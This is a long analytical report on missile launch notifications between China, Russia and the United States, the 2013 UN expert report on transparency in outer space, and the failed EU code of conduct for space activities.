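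All 41 countries subscribe to the Hague Code, and the statement recommends the Code as one way to exchange notices. Rodgers and colleagues mistakenly say that the 24-hour minimum comes from the Code. Liang explains that subscribing states have recommended 24 hours in private, while the binding versions are in the 1988 agreement and in China's agreement with Russia. The agreement with Russia would have been the signatories' best precedent, because it shows that China has already accepted the same minimum notice for other launches, but they did not mention it.

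China's ambassador for disarmament, Li Chijiang, replied the same day that China had not subscribed to the Code and so was not bound by it, according to Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026). Li described the July notices as a goodwill gesture that the United States was now using against China. The Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique understood Li to mean that China's earlier voluntary notices did not oblige it to send any in future either. The next day, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the signatories of hypocrisy, according to Xinhua's *China urges relevant countries to stop abusing multilateral arms control mechanisms* (2026).

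Li was right about the Code, which is only politically binding even on its subscribers. Other governments therefore cannot rely on China to give notice of its missile tests in the Pacific. If China fires another missile there and says nothing, they will not be able to tell from its silence whether it forgot, chose secrecy or had another reason.

Li also argued that China had conducted only three ICBM tests, the fewest among the five nuclear-weapon states. This can be true only if Li was leaving out tests inside China. Liang describes earlier successful tests of intercontinental missiles towards the west of the country, and the US Defense Department reported that in 2021 China tested more ballistic missiles of all kinds than the rest of the world combined. China has made few launches over the open ocean, and these are more relevant to Pacific islanders, but a warning officer would also want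 to know about the others.

The charge of American double standards is stronger. Global Times' *Whom do 41 countries think they are scaring?* (2026), an editorial in a state-controlled newspaper, points out that the best-known American notices go to Russia under a bilateral agreement, not a universal standard. It also recalls a 2015 Trident missile test off southern California that alarmed people on shore after vague warnings. In 2010 the United States promised to send notices through the Code, but that promise also left out some launches. Still, these American shortcomings do not show that a few hours' notice is enough.

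### Why Russia and not the United States

China's officials and outside analysts have given several reasons for its reluctance. A good explanation also has to account for the agreement with Russia.

Chinese officials have objected that established missile powers wrote the Hague Code and neglected developing countries that want their own space rockets. They would rather discuss the subject at the United Nations. These objections may explain why China has not joined the Code, but they are no reason to refuse a bilateral agreement. China could negotiate the terms of such an agreement itself, as it did with Russia.

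In unofficial talks, Chinese participants have also argued that launch notices should be part of a wider settlement that addresses the imbalance between nuclear arsenals. The Russian agreement weakens that argument, because China entered it in 2009 without insisting that Russia first reduce its far larger arsenal. But the two countries had already promised in 1994 not to use nuclear weapons first against each other and not to aim strategic nuclear missiles at each other. China has long promoted no-first-use pledges as a way to reduce nuclear risk, so its leaders may have found it easier to agree on launch notices with a government that had made one.

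Secrecy is the reason analysts mention most. China relies heavily on missiles carried by road vehicles, which survive by staying hidden, and regular notices could reveal patterns in its testing. Notice could also give American ships and aircraft time to get into position to record a flight. The Global Times editorial cites unnamed analysts who think the United States wants a longer "notification period" so it can probe Chinese military secrets.

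China already promises to tell Russia the date, time, launch area and impact area of covered tests at least a day ahead, so it evidently considers these facts safe to share with at least one foreign government. The agreement limits the harm from disclosure by keeping notices confidential and allowing two omissions a year, and a similar agreement with the United States could do the same.

The secrecy argument is more convincing for tests at sea. American ships can wait near an impact area in the open ocean but not near one in the deserts of western China, and a few hours' notice may not give them time to get there. But before the July test, China warned mariners about the danger areas and told Australia, a close American ally, about 23 hours ahead. After that, notifying Washington late probably protected little.

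Alberque and colleagues also suggest that China fears criticism for the number of missiles it tests. Confidential notices would make such criticism less likely, although American officials could still cite the total in general terms. Russia has had little reason to embarrass China by doing so.

Another worry is that reducing the risk of an accident would make American forces bolder near China. If American commanders believed that a collision or a misread launch could not escalate, they might sail closer to Taiwan or through more of the South China Sea. China's 2025 white paper on arms control similarly accuses unnamed states of "creating crises while calling for the reduction of nuclear risks". On this view, some danger helps China by keeping rivals away.

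The agreement with Russia is consistent with this reasoning. By 2009 China and Russia had settled most of their border disputes and withdrawn forces from the frontier, so China had little to gain from keeping Russia nervous. China's other dealings with the United States also fit. It agreed to rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014 and 2015, then refused to apply them in waters it claims in the South China Sea. In August 2022 it cut off military contacts. But the worry makes more sense for rules about ships than for launch notices, because notice of a missile test gives an American captain no reason to sail closer to Taiwan.

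Geography probably explains as much as any other factor why China notifies Russia but not the United States. Russia pressed for an agreement because Chinese missiles were flying towards it. China seldom tested towards the east before 2024, and American test missiles over the Pacific do not threaten Chinese territory, so neither the United States nor China had the same practical reason to ask for notices. But the shortest routes from China to the continental United States begin towards the north or north-east, so the 2009 agreement gives Russia, and not the United States, notice of the Chinese tests that would at first look most like an attack on the United States.

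None of these reasons seems sufficient alone, but political distrust and the lack of an obvious benefit together account for most of the difference. The benefit may be growing, because China is building its own early-warning system and its officers will increasingly have to interpret American launches that they could not detect before. The United States can expect more Chinese missiles over the Pacific if China makes such tests routine.

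### Proposals for an American–Chinese agreement

In December 2024 Maloney proposed that the United States and China give each other at least 24 hours' notice of tests of missiles with a range of 2,000 km or more, including the missile's launch and landing locations. The threshold is almost the same as in China's agreement with Russia, but the proposal would cover launches in every direction. Maloney wanted the State Department to draft a text and the two presidents to discuss it at a neutral place such as Hanoi. Until then, Maloney wanted the United States to keep announcing its own tests to China, even if China did not do the same.

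Maloney also advised keeping launch notices separate from any limits on China's arsenal. That seems right, because the United States and the Soviet Union could sign their 1988 agreement only after separating it from START. This approach would probably not satisfy those in China who want a wider settlement first, but China signed its agreement with Russia without one.

Rodgers and colleagues argued after the July test that there were "no downsides" to giving proper notice. That is an overstatement, because notice would give the United States some opportunity to collect intelligence. Advocates would be more persuasive if they acknowledged this drawback and offered China the protections it accepted in 2009. A clause allowing two unannounced launches a year would let China keep some tests secret, but the United States would probably object, because it has never accepted such a clause with Russia.

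Alberque and colleagues recommended in May 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping use their coming summits to commit both countries to talks on launch notices, starting from China's 2024 notice. They suggest beginning with a political declaration about preventing misunderstandings, then working out practical steps, perhaps with centres like those in Washington and Moscow. They also want to revive a working group on crisis communications, which last met in October 2024. They doubt a three-way agreement with Russia is possible, because Russia insists that Britain and France join any nuclear arms control talks that go beyond the two largest powers.

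Many American attempts to use the existing hotlines with China have failed, partly because the Communist Party wants political control over direct contact with the United States. Launch notices avoid this problem if leaders approve them in advance. China's leaders have evidently done this for its notices to Russia, which have to meet deadlines.

Trump and Xi met for three days in Washington in September 2026. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The article does not mention launch notices, but the military memorandum could still include them, since China's one-page account of the summit gave few details. An earlier memorandum, signed in 2014, was supposed to encourage notices of major military activities, but it let each country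 decide whether to send any.

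## The 2013 UN expert report on transparency in outer space

Chinese officials have said that they would rather discuss launch notices at the United Nations than join the Hague Code. The UN already has a text on the subject, which a Chinese diplomat helped to write. In July 2013, experts from 15 countries agreed on the list of voluntary measures in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Transparency and Confidence-Building Measures* (2013). They recommended advance notice of space launches and cited the Hague Code as an example, but they gave launches only one short paragraph. Most of the other notices on the list concern objects already in orbit, which can collide, break apart or fall back to Earth.

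### Why the General Assembly wanted a study

A UN group of governmental experts is a small committee that studies one subject and reports to the General Assembly. The Secretary-General sets it up at the Assembly's request and tries to give each region a fair share of the seats. Governments supply the experts, most of whom are officials. In resolution 65/68 of December 2010, the Assembly requested a group to study transparency and confidence-building measures (TCBMs) in outer space.

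An earlier UN group had studied the same subject in 1993, when few countries could operate satellites. By 2013, more than 60 states and other bodies owned or ran over 1,000 working satellites, and orbits were becoming crowded with debris. In 2007, China destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapon test, leaving more than 3,000 pieces of debris. In 2009, a working American communications satellite accidentally collided with a dead Russian one. SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Group Reaches Consensus on TCBMs for Space Activities* (2013) credits these two events with starting the debate about keeping space usable.

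Governments also had a diplomatic reason to try modest steps. In a later speech, *Statement to the UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), Peter Martinez, South Africa's expert in the group, explains that most space technology has both civilian and military uses and that governments have never agreed on what counts as a space weapon. A spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it could also damage it. China and Russia had proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space, and the European Union was promoting a voluntary code of conduct. Governments that disliked one or both of these proposals could still discuss notices.

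The five permanent members of the Security Council each had an expert in the group, and the other experts came from Brazil, Chile, Italy, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Romania, South Africa, South Korea, Sri Lanka and Ukraine. Victor Vasiliev, a Russian diplomat based in Geneva, chaired it. India and Japan, which both launch their own satellites, had no expert in the group, although *Transparency and Confidence-Building Measures in Outer Space Activities* (2013), the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' book edition of the report, includes a paper from Japan. Most members were diplomats or came from space agencies and research bodies. Only Kazakhstan's expert came from a defence ministry, so almost nobody in the group came from the organisations that would have to announce what military satellites were doing.

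The experts met for a total of three weeks, in July 2012, April 2013 and July 2013, and reached agreement on 12 July 2013. They worked by consensus, which probably explains much of the report's cautious wording.

### The measures on the list

The report recommends that states publish their space policies and strategies, including those on security, and disclose their military space spending through the UN's existing channels for military budgets. They "may" add information on military doctrine. A published budget shows a rival roughly how much a state is spending, but not on which systems.

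The next measures concern orbits. States could exchange basic data on each object's orbit and warn government and private operators when two objects may pass dangerously close. States should also register their satellites with the UN as soon as practicable and open their national registers to the public. The Registration Convention of 1975 already required its parties to register their satellites.

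The experts asked for notice of a rocket's mission as well as its launch. This goes further than the Hague Code, under which states give the class of rocket but not the purpose of the flight.

The report then lists four events for which states should send what it calls risk reduction notifications:

| Event | Who should be told |
|---|---|
| A planned manoeuvre that may endanger another state's satellite | States that may be affected |
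| An uncontrolled re-entry that may cause serious damage or radioactive contamination | States that may be affected, the UN Secretary-General and relevant international organisations |
| An emergency, such as a malfunction or loss of control that makes a collision or dangerous re-entry much more likely | States that may be affected |
| The deliberate destruction of a satellite or rocket stage | States that may be affected |

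The report recommends that states avoid deliberately destroying objects in orbit if this would leave long-lived debris. If they decide that the destruction is necessary, they should explain beforehand how they will keep it at a low enough altitude for the fragments to fall out of orbit soon. This notice would reveal a weapon test in advance, so it would be harder for a military to accept than the other three notices.

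States may also invite foreign experts to launch sites and control centres, or demonstrate their rockets. The experts recommended regular consultations to address questions about any of these measures, partly to clear up "ambiguous situations". American and Russian negotiators had used the same phrase in 2000 for their joint warning centre. The experts also recommended that governments, international organisations and companies with space programmes each name a contact point, and that the UN's offices for disarmament and for outer space coordinate their work.

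None of the four notices has a deadline, a standard form or a fixed channel. States should send the first three "in a timely manner" and as far as practicable, and the report says repeatedly that states should act consistently with their national interests. The much shorter 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union specifies what to send, where to send it and by when, most of which the 2013 report leaves states to work out.

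### A test for a good measure

The experts also set out criteria for judging a proposed measure, which the Hague Code's drafters had not done. A measure should be clear, practical and proven, meaning that at least one state or other actor has already shown that it works. Others, alone or together, must be able to confirm that a state is carrying it out. It should also reduce the causes of mistrust and miscalculation.

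The requirement that a measure be proven favours measures already in use. Launch notices meet it easily because the United States and the Soviet Union had exchanged them since 1988. A new kind of notice cannot meet it until someone has tried it without waiting for an agreement. Martinez sees this as an advantage, arguing that any state can adopt a measure alone and that the measure becomes an international norm as more states follow it consistently.

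The confirmation requirement would be hard to meet for several items on the experts' own list. Outsiders can see that a government has published a figure for military space spending, but they have few ways to check whether it is complete. A doctrine is equally hard to check, and publishing one may increase mistrust. Participants at an expert meeting in January 2025 warned that other states could read a published doctrine as a threat if nobody explained it to them, according to *Transparency and confidence building measures* (2025), a summary of the meeting by the British conference centre Wilton Park.

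To apply the criteria, the experts drew up a table of who, what, why, when and how questions, to be answered once for carrying out the measure and once for confirming it. The planned manoeuvre is a good test case because operators often change their satellites' orbits. The answers here come partly from the report and partly from how satellites are operated.

| | Carrying it out | Confirming it |
|---|---|---|
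| Who | The state responsible for the satellite, usually through the agency or company that flies it | The state that receives the notice, and anyone able to track both satellites |
| What | A message about a planned change of orbit that could endanger someone else's satellite | That the message came before the manoeuvre, and that the satellite moved as announced |
| Why | The other operator can predict the satellite's position and avoid steering into it | Operators learn whether they can rely on the next message |
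| When | "In a timely manner", with no number of hours | After the manoeuvre, once sensors have measured the new orbit |
| How | No prescribed form or channel | By comparing the announced orbit with the measured one |

The measure has a clear purpose. Suppose an operator speeds up a satellite by one centimetre per second in its direction of flight. The new orbit takes slightly longer to complete, so the satellite falls behind its old schedule by roughly three times the change in speed multiplied by the time elapsed, or about 2.6 km after a day. A manoeuvre too small for anyone else to notice at once can therefore make the previous day's forecast of a close approach useless.

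In a similar case in 2021, China's space station moved out of the way of one Starlink satellite in July and another in October, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China slams US after space station's close encounters with Elon Musk's satellites* (2021). Starlink is the American company SpaceX's internet network. China complained in a note to the UN that December. In a passage quoted by The Space Review, China wrote that the October satellite had been manoeuvring continuously and that its "manoeuvre strategy was unknown". The astronomer Jonathan McDowell then checked public orbital data and confirmed the close approaches. People outside both governments could therefore confirm where the satellites had been, which most states cannot do for a missile launch. They could not tell from orbital data whether anyone had sent a warning.

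The table's answers to "when", "how" and part of "what" are weak. The experts did not say how close an approach must be before it needs a notice, so two operators with different safety margins could disagree in good faith about whether one was due. The answer to "who" is also awkward. China complained to the UN about the United States, which must supervise its companies' activities in space under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, but SpaceX was steering the satellites. A notice that went from SpaceX to the US government, then to the Chinese government, then to the Chinese control room might well arrive after the two spacecraft had passed each other.

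### Warnings between China and the United States

NASA had been sending China notices of this kind for years. Alvin Drew, NASA's director for space sustainability, told a congress in Sydney in October 2025 that when NASA expected a close approach, it would write to the Chinese, ask them to hold still, and then move its own satellite. The day before Drew spoke, China's space agency had sent NASA such a notice for the first time. Space.com's *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision* (2025) quotes the message as "We recommend you hold still. We'll do the maneuver."

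The second half of that message matters as much as the warning, because if both operators learn of the danger and both move, they may steer their satellites into each other. A radar officer who receives a launch notice only has to recognise the missile and do nothing, but satellite operators have to know which of them will move.

Drew was speaking for the agency that received the message, so his account is good evidence that China sent it. But this is only one case, and nothing in his account connects it with the 2013 report. Both countries were launching large networks of satellites, and the message suggests that China had become able to predict close approaches well enough to warn others. These seem likelier causes than a 12-year-old list of recommendations. The contact is still notable because an American law, the Wolf Amendment, blocks most dealings between NASA and Chinese state bodies.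 This kind of message may have got through because neither side gains from a collision.

Space agencies cannot manage ordinary traffic by messaging each other, however. Starlink satellites made more than 355,000 avoidance manoeuvres in a year, or about 970 a day, as Pultarova (2026) reported in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. At that rate, operators need to automatically exchange files of predicted positions, known as ephemerides. SatNews' *SpaceX Identifies Unshared Ephemeris Data as Primary Orbital Collision Hazard* (2026) reports that the company considers unshared ephemerides the main collision hazard in low orbit. SpaceX has an interest in saying so, since its fleet accounts for so much of the traffic and other operators would have to make the changes. Sayers (2026), in *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International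 Obstacle*, points out that the company's plan depends on its rivals' cooperation.

### Anti-satellite tests

States have changed their behaviour more visibly on destructive tests, but through national commitments rather than the route in the report. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out such tests, and other governments made the same promise. A UN General Assembly resolution of December 2023 took note of these commitments.

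A promise not to test is easier to check than a promise to give notice, because radar can detect the fragments of a destroyed satellite and nobody has to decide whether a warning was early enough. Martinez's idea of norms that grow from one state's example fits these pledges well, but the pledges cover only destructive tests with missiles fired from the Earth. China tested a new anti-satellite weapon in orbit in October 2026, according to a Reuters report that Wall (2026) summarised in *China just tested a mysterious satellite-smashing weapon in Earth orbit*. The usual pledge would not cover a weapon already in orbit. The experts' recommendation on deliberate break-ups is broader and would apply if the Chinese test destroyed anything, but few details of the test are public.

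### What the UN did with the report

According to the United Nations catalogue, China, Russia and the United States jointly submitted the draft resolution on the report. The General Assembly adopted it on 5 December 2013. In the resolution, *Transparency and confidence-building measures in outer space activities* (2013), the Assembly welcomed the report, encouraged member states to carry out its measures voluntarily, and referred the report to three UN bodies.

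One of them, the Conference on Disarmament, again failed in 2023 to agree even on a programme of work. The Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space was already writing guidelines for keeping space usable long-term, and its members and the 2013 experts aligned the two texts. The guidelines encourage fuller registration of satellites, for example.

The third body, the UN Disarmament Commission, took until 2023 to adopt recommendations on how to put the 2013 measures into practice. The yearbook of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs describes this as a bright spot because the Commission had not reached consensus on any recommendations since 2017. The recommendations take up four pages of the United Nations' *Report of the Disarmament Commission for 2023* (2023).

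Meanwhile governments disagreed about what kind of rules to pursue. Russia and China wanted a treaty against weapons in space, while Britain and the United States preferred rules of responsible behaviour, whatever the technology. In 2021 a General Assembly committee voted 163 to 8, with 9 abstentions, for a working group on such rules, and Russia and China voted against it, according to Payload's *UN Committee Votes “Yes” on Space Norms Resolution*. *Recommendations by states from the Third Session of the UN OEWG*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, describes how by early 2023 many of the group's members were interested in notice and consultation before one state's spacecraft approaches another's. The group's last session ended on 1 September 2023 without an agreed report.

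A new group of governmental experts did better in 2024 on a harder subject. It had to recommend elements of a legally binding agreement to prevent an arms race in space, and it adopted its report by consensus, according to the text in WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 GA1Uni Study Guide* (2025). The report's list of possible confidence-building measures drew on the 2013 list.

Another working group, open to all states, began in April 2025. It is due to meet in Geneva for two weeks a year until 2028, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Project Ploughshares' *Open in Name Only* (2025) describes a first session slowed by procedure, and Jessica West, a researcher there, saw only cautious progress in the second. Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026), which summarises a Breaking Defense report, says the group had produced "arguably very little"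 by the end of its second year.

Support for the 2013 measures has also weakened in the General Assembly. In 2023 its disarmament committee approved the regular resolution on them without a vote. In late 2025 the Assembly adopted the latest version by 173 votes to 3, according to the United Nations account of the meeting. The United States, which had co-sponsored the resolution in 2013, voted against it, as did Israel and Ukraine. A vote against a resolution isn't necessarily a vote against each measure it mentions, and earlier versions also referred to the Chinese and Russian draft treaty. But the 2025 text did call on states to support the report's "full range of conclusions and recommendations".

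### How much the consensus was worth

The US State Department called the report a "landmark consensus" in 2013. The Brazilian space lawyer Monserrat-Filho (2014), in *Governance with Transparency and Confidence in the Sky*, considered it a great step forward and disagreed with the writer Bharath Gopalaswamy, who had called it "a modest but important start". The Stimson Center's *GGE Report on Transparency and Confidence-Building Measures in Outer Space Activities* stressed that China and Russia had endorsed the idea of a code of conduct for the first time. That interpretation reads a lot into one sentence, which lists a code as one of several possible forms of political commitment.

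The best argument for the report is that governments keep using it. The Disarmament Commission and the 2024 experts both built on it, the Commission in 2023, the same year the working group on responsible behaviour failed. Delegations were still citing it in Geneva in July 2026. States evidently accept its list even when they cannot agree on a treaty or new rules, and negotiators can start from it without renegotiating every definition.

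Little has been set up to carry out the measures agreed in 2013. The experts recommended then that everyone with a space programme name a contact point, but in January 2025 the participants at Wilton Park were still proposing a network of national contact points. They also noted that no platform existed specifically for carrying out the measures, and they suggested public databases to track what states were doing. It is hard to say how many states follow the 2013 measures, because they have no equivalent of the Hague Code's annual declarations, which make it possible to count who is taking part.

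The lack of a channel would be fairly easy to fix. The Secure World Foundation, an organisation that works on the safe use of space, proposed using Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty in its *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026). Under that article, states already agree to inform the UN Secretary-General of their space activities as far as is feasible, and the UN passes the information on. A notice sent this way would reach every government, whereas one on a national website reaches only those who look for it. This channel would suit plans announced weeks ahead better than a manoeuvre due in three hours.

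A channel would not help with information that a state has decided to withhold. In early December 2026, Russia told the UN that it would stop reporting its military satellites (Gohd, 2026, *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites*). Registration was among the least demanding measures on the 2013 list, since it takes place after the launch and had been a legal duty for decades. A Russian diplomat chaired the group that recommended it. Other states can still track Russia's satellites with radars and telescopes, but those show a satellite's orbit, while states are also expected to register its purpose.

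## The European Union's failed code of conduct for space

While the UN experts were writing their 2013 report, the European Union was promoting a voluntary code of conduct for space. The code would have made many of the same measures standing commitments, with a central office to pass on notices and a yearly meeting to discuss them. The EU worked on it for almost eight years. In July 2015, delegations from 109 states came to New York to negotiate the text, but the negotiations never started.

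### From the first draft to Luxembourg

The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, wrote an earlier code in 2002 that focused on deliberate interference with satellites and deliberate creation of debris. The center's co-founder Michael Krepon recalls in *How Much Longer for a Space Code of Conduct?* that George W. Bush's administration had no interest in space diplomacy. The EU took up the idea in September 2007, after the UN General Assembly had asked for proposals on transparency in space and China had destroyed one of its own satellites that January. In December 2008 EU governments approved a first text, the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions and draft Code of Conduct for outer space activities* (2008), as a basis for talks with other countries.

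Most of those talks were with one government at a time. Governments sent comments to Brussels, where officials prepared the next version, a method that Paul Meyer, a former Canadian ambassador for disarmament, calls "hub and spoke" in *The Diplomacy of Space Security* (2014). He reports complaints that suggestions had "disappeared into a black hole in Brussels". The EU intended to have the Council of the European Union's *Revised Draft Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities* (2010) adopted at a special diplomatic conference. That year Sergio Marchisio, who chaired the New York meeting five years later, described the project in *Draft Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities* as "a self-sustained initiative" and expected UN bodies to be kept informed of its progress.

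In January 2012 the United States declined to adopt the EU's draft but agreed to work on an international code based on it, according to the Secure World Foundation (2013). That June the EU presented a new version to some 40 states in Vienna. It announced another meeting for October and hoped to finish the code in 2013, but neither the October meeting nor a replacement planned for January took place.

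The EU then held three rounds of consultations open to all states, in Kyiv in May 2013, Bangkok in November 2013 and Luxembourg in May 2014. More than 80 states attended at least one of them, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2015/203* (2015). By then the draft had changed considerably:

| | 2008 draft | 2014 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of launches | None | Yes |
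| Who receives notices | Subscribing states that may be affected | All states that may be affected |
| Reasons that justify destroying a space object | Safety, or reducing debris | Safety, reducing debris, or the UN Charter, including self-defence |
| Who may request consultations | Any subscribing state that suspects a breach | A subscribing state that suspects a breach and may be directly affected |
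| Regular meetings | Every two years | Every year |

### What the 2014 draft contained

The March 2014 version, the European External Action Service's *Draft International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities* (2014), covered civil, commercial and military activities and was not legally binding. Its central rule was that subscribing states would refrain from any action that damages or destroys a space object, apart from the exceptions in the table. Even under an exception, they would create as little debris as practicable. They would also limit debris from routine operations and follow the UN's 2007 space debris guidelines.

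China's 2007 weapon test does not obviously fit any of the exceptions to the rule. In February 2008 the United States shot down its own failed spy satellite, saying that the toxic fuel on board endangered people. Krepon and many foreign governments saw this as a response to China's test, but the safety exception would have allowed it. According to Meyer, critics of the draft thought the exceptions left large loopholes. Each state would indeed have judged for itself whether an exception applied, though it would have had to give a reason.

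Subscribing states would notify potentially affected states of launches, risky manoeuvres, predicted collisions, dangerous re-entries and malfunctions that made an accident more likely. They would also report collisions and break-ups that had already created measurable debris. As in the 2013 expert report, notices were due "in a timely manner", with no deadline in hours. The draft did not specify what a launch notice should contain, so it was vaguer on this point than the Hague Code.

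The draft was more specific about how notices would reach other states. If a subscribing state lost control of a satellite carrying radioactive material, it could send a notice to a Central Point of Contact naming the countries that might be affected, and the contact point would distribute it through an electronic system. A subscribing state under the satellite's path that suspected a breach of the code could use the same system to request consultations, which had to take place soon enough to reduce the danger. Afterwards, the subscribing states could agree by consensus to send a group of experts to study the incident, whose findings would be advisory.

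Each year subscribing states would also share their space policies (including security policies), their main programmes and their procedures for avoiding accidents. The 2013 experts had recommended that states disclose their military space spending, but the draft did not require this. Meyer thought the yearly meetings and other standing arrangements were the most promising part of the draft. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has no such arrangements, and its parties had never met as a group.

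### The week in New York

The EU had prepared for a real negotiation. In February 2015 it set aside about €1.3 million for the next stage, including up to three negotiating meetings. It also circulated a new draft dated May 2015. Ninety-four governments had registered for the first meeting shortly before it began, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Negotiations on International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities*.

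The meeting ran from 27 to 31 July at UN headquarters. According to the chair's summary, which Marchisio (2015) published as *Multilateral Negotiations on an International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities*, the programme changed at the start of the week in response to participants' comments. Delegations would discuss both the code and the process for negotiating it, but "in a non-negotiating mode".

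The Space Review's *The International Code of Conduct* attributes the change to an objection that the EU had no UN mandate, so holding a meeting in a UN building did not make it a UN negotiation. Several delegations added that even with a General Assembly mandate, other countries could propose their own texts. This was a more serious threat to the EU's position, because its draft would have become one proposal among several. Diplomatic Courier's *New Tensions on How to Regulate Outer Space* quotes a joint statement by Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa (the BRICS countries) calling for "inclusive and consensus-based multilateral negotiations within the framework of the UN".

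Delegations spent much of the week debating where to negotiate the code. Some suggested the Conference on Disarmament, but it was deadlocked and gave priority to binding treaties. Many thought the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space suitable because of its technical expertise, although it deals only with civil uses. Both bodies also have restricted membership. Many others preferred the General Assembly, which includes every UN member and can deal with civil and military matters together. Another suggestion was for a group of like-minded states to finish the code and invite others to join later.

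Marchisio, the chair, concluded that the "most supported way forward" was to negotiate within the UN under a General Assembly mandate, but the delegations took no formal decision. Farnsworth reports in *No End in Sight for Space Code* that in August the EU's envoy, Jacek Bylica, complained that work on space safety could not be "held hostage to political or procedural considerations".

On 11 January 2016 Mallory Stewart, a US deputy assistant secretary of state, called the negotiations "unsuccessful". Arms Control Today's *Space Code Process Called 'Unsuccessful'* (2016) describes this as the first time an American official had publicly admitted failure. The United States had supported the code, so Stewart had no obvious reason to exaggerate the failure. The EU was still discussing what to do next but had announced no further negotiations.

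Stewart blamed the code's failure on a lack of agreement about basic terms such as "space weapon" and "peaceful use". Serra (2020), in *The Legal Framework for Conventional Military Activities in Outer Space*, also thinks the code failed partly because it avoided key definitions. But better definitions would probably not have saved it. The draft's main rule covered damage to satellites from any cause, so it did not need a definition of a weapon. China and Russia defined space weapons in their proposed treaty, and Serra notes that this definition drew heavy criticism.

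### The objections and the replies

The complaint about late consultation had the most support. Russia, China, India, Brazil, Bangladesh and many Latin American states said in Kyiv that the EU had not consulted them enough, as Irsten reports in *The consultation process for the International Code of Conduct for Outer Space*. Even Krepon, who wanted the code adopted, wrote in *Space Code of Conduct Mugged in New York* (Arms Control Wonk, 2015) that the critics were "exactly right" on this point.

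Bylica (2014), in *International Code of Conduct*, replied that experts from 61 states had come to Kyiv, while the UN's committee on the peaceful uses of outer space had 74 members and the 2013 expert group only 15. These figures show that the consultations had become broad by 2013, but leave the complaint about the previous five years unanswered. EU officials also still decided which suggestions went into the next draft.

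The EU defended the lack of a UN mandate by arguing that no existing UN body suited a code for both civil and military activities. Meyer suggests that avoiding the deadlocked Conference on Disarmament could also have been seen as prudent. Egypt, Pakistan, the Philippines, Russia and Sri Lanka still wanted to use a UN forum. In Luxembourg, African states wanted the finished code to come under the UN but did not insist on negotiating it within the UN.

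The dispute over self-defence concerned a few words in the code. The 2008 draft included self-defence as a general principle, but the 2013 draft made it one of the reasons that could justify destroying a satellite. Brazil, Chile, China, Mexico and Pakistan warned that mentioning self-defence could encourage an arms race. Some critics cited the invasion of Iraq, which George W. Bush had justified as self-defence against a future threat, and feared that the United States might use the same argument to start a war in space.

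Supporters answered that the UN Charter already gives every state the right to self-defence, and Krepon added that the treaty Russia and China had proposed protected it too. The supporters were right about the law, because a voluntary code could neither grant nor remove the right. But because the code listed self-defence among its exceptions, a reader could take it as permission to attack satellites. In Luxembourg, China proposed keeping the reference to the Charter and deleting the words about self-defence, and Canada and Germany supported this. Sweden, an EU member, said in October 2015 that the reference did not belong in a code, according to the UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the joint ad hoc meeting* (2015). Governments on both sides were so close that they seem to have been able to settle this disagreement.

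The dispute over military activities was harder. Russia, China, Brazil, Thailand, Ethiopia, Ukraine and Belarus wanted the code to cover only peaceful uses. Bylica replied that rules on debris and collisions make sense only if they apply to every spacecraft, "regardless of their payload". A fragment from a military satellite is as dangerous as one from a weather satellite, and many satellites serve both civil and military users. A purely civil code would also have left out anti-satellite tests, which had been a major reason for writing the code.

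Newer space powers worried about costs and access. Under the UN debris guidelines, operators should remove satellites from crowded low orbits after their missions. This can require extra fuel, which makes a satellite heavier or shortens its working life. The established powers had launched satellites for decades without such rules. According to Diplomatic Courier, some delegates compared the code with the nuclear nonproliferation regime and suspected the West of trying to limit their future programmes. The code did promise every state access to space and encourage cooperation with developing countries, and it would have added little cost for a state that already followed the UN guidelines. But it did not guarantee the technology and technical help that African states requested.

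Russia and China preferred a legally binding treaty against placing weapons in space and presented a revised draft two weeks after the Luxembourg meeting. According to Farnsworth's *Fate of Space Code Remains Unclear*, American officials objected that the draft had no effective verification and did not ban ground-based anti-satellite missiles. Australia and Italy argued that a voluntary code could come first and a treaty later.

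### Procedure and substance

For Russia and China, at least, the procedural complaints seem to have mattered less than the code's contents. Objections to procedure should weaken once the procedure improves, but after the EU opened its consultations to everyone in 2013, the main opponents concentrated on the forum and the mandate. After the New York meeting, a resolution could have started talks in the General Assembly. South Africa suggested elements for a mandate that October, but the Assembly never authorised negotiations on the code.

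The code also conflicted with Chinese and Russian interests. It would have discouraged tests of ground-based anti-satellite missiles, which China had carried out and Russia was developing. The treaty the two countries proposed would have restricted weapons in orbit, which they feared the United States was planning, but not ground-based missiles. At the UN in October 2015, Russia's representative said that other space security problems would be hard to resolve until states had dealt with weapons in space.

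In the 2013 report, the Chinese and Russian experts had accepted the idea of a code but not the EU's text, so opposing that text was consistent with the report. The argument that a voluntary code would compete with a treaty is harder to reconcile with the report, because the experts had also agreed that voluntary measures could prepare the way for binding ones. In October 2015 Victor Vasiliev, the group's Russian chair, still said it was important to find a suitable procedure for advancing the code.

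For other countries the procedure mattered more. In October 2015 India was still protesting its exclusion from the expert group. But it also had a military interest. The head of an Indian defence institute wrote in the foreword to Lele (2012), *Decoding the International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities*, that the code might restrict India's option of testing an anti-satellite weapon. India tested one in 2019.

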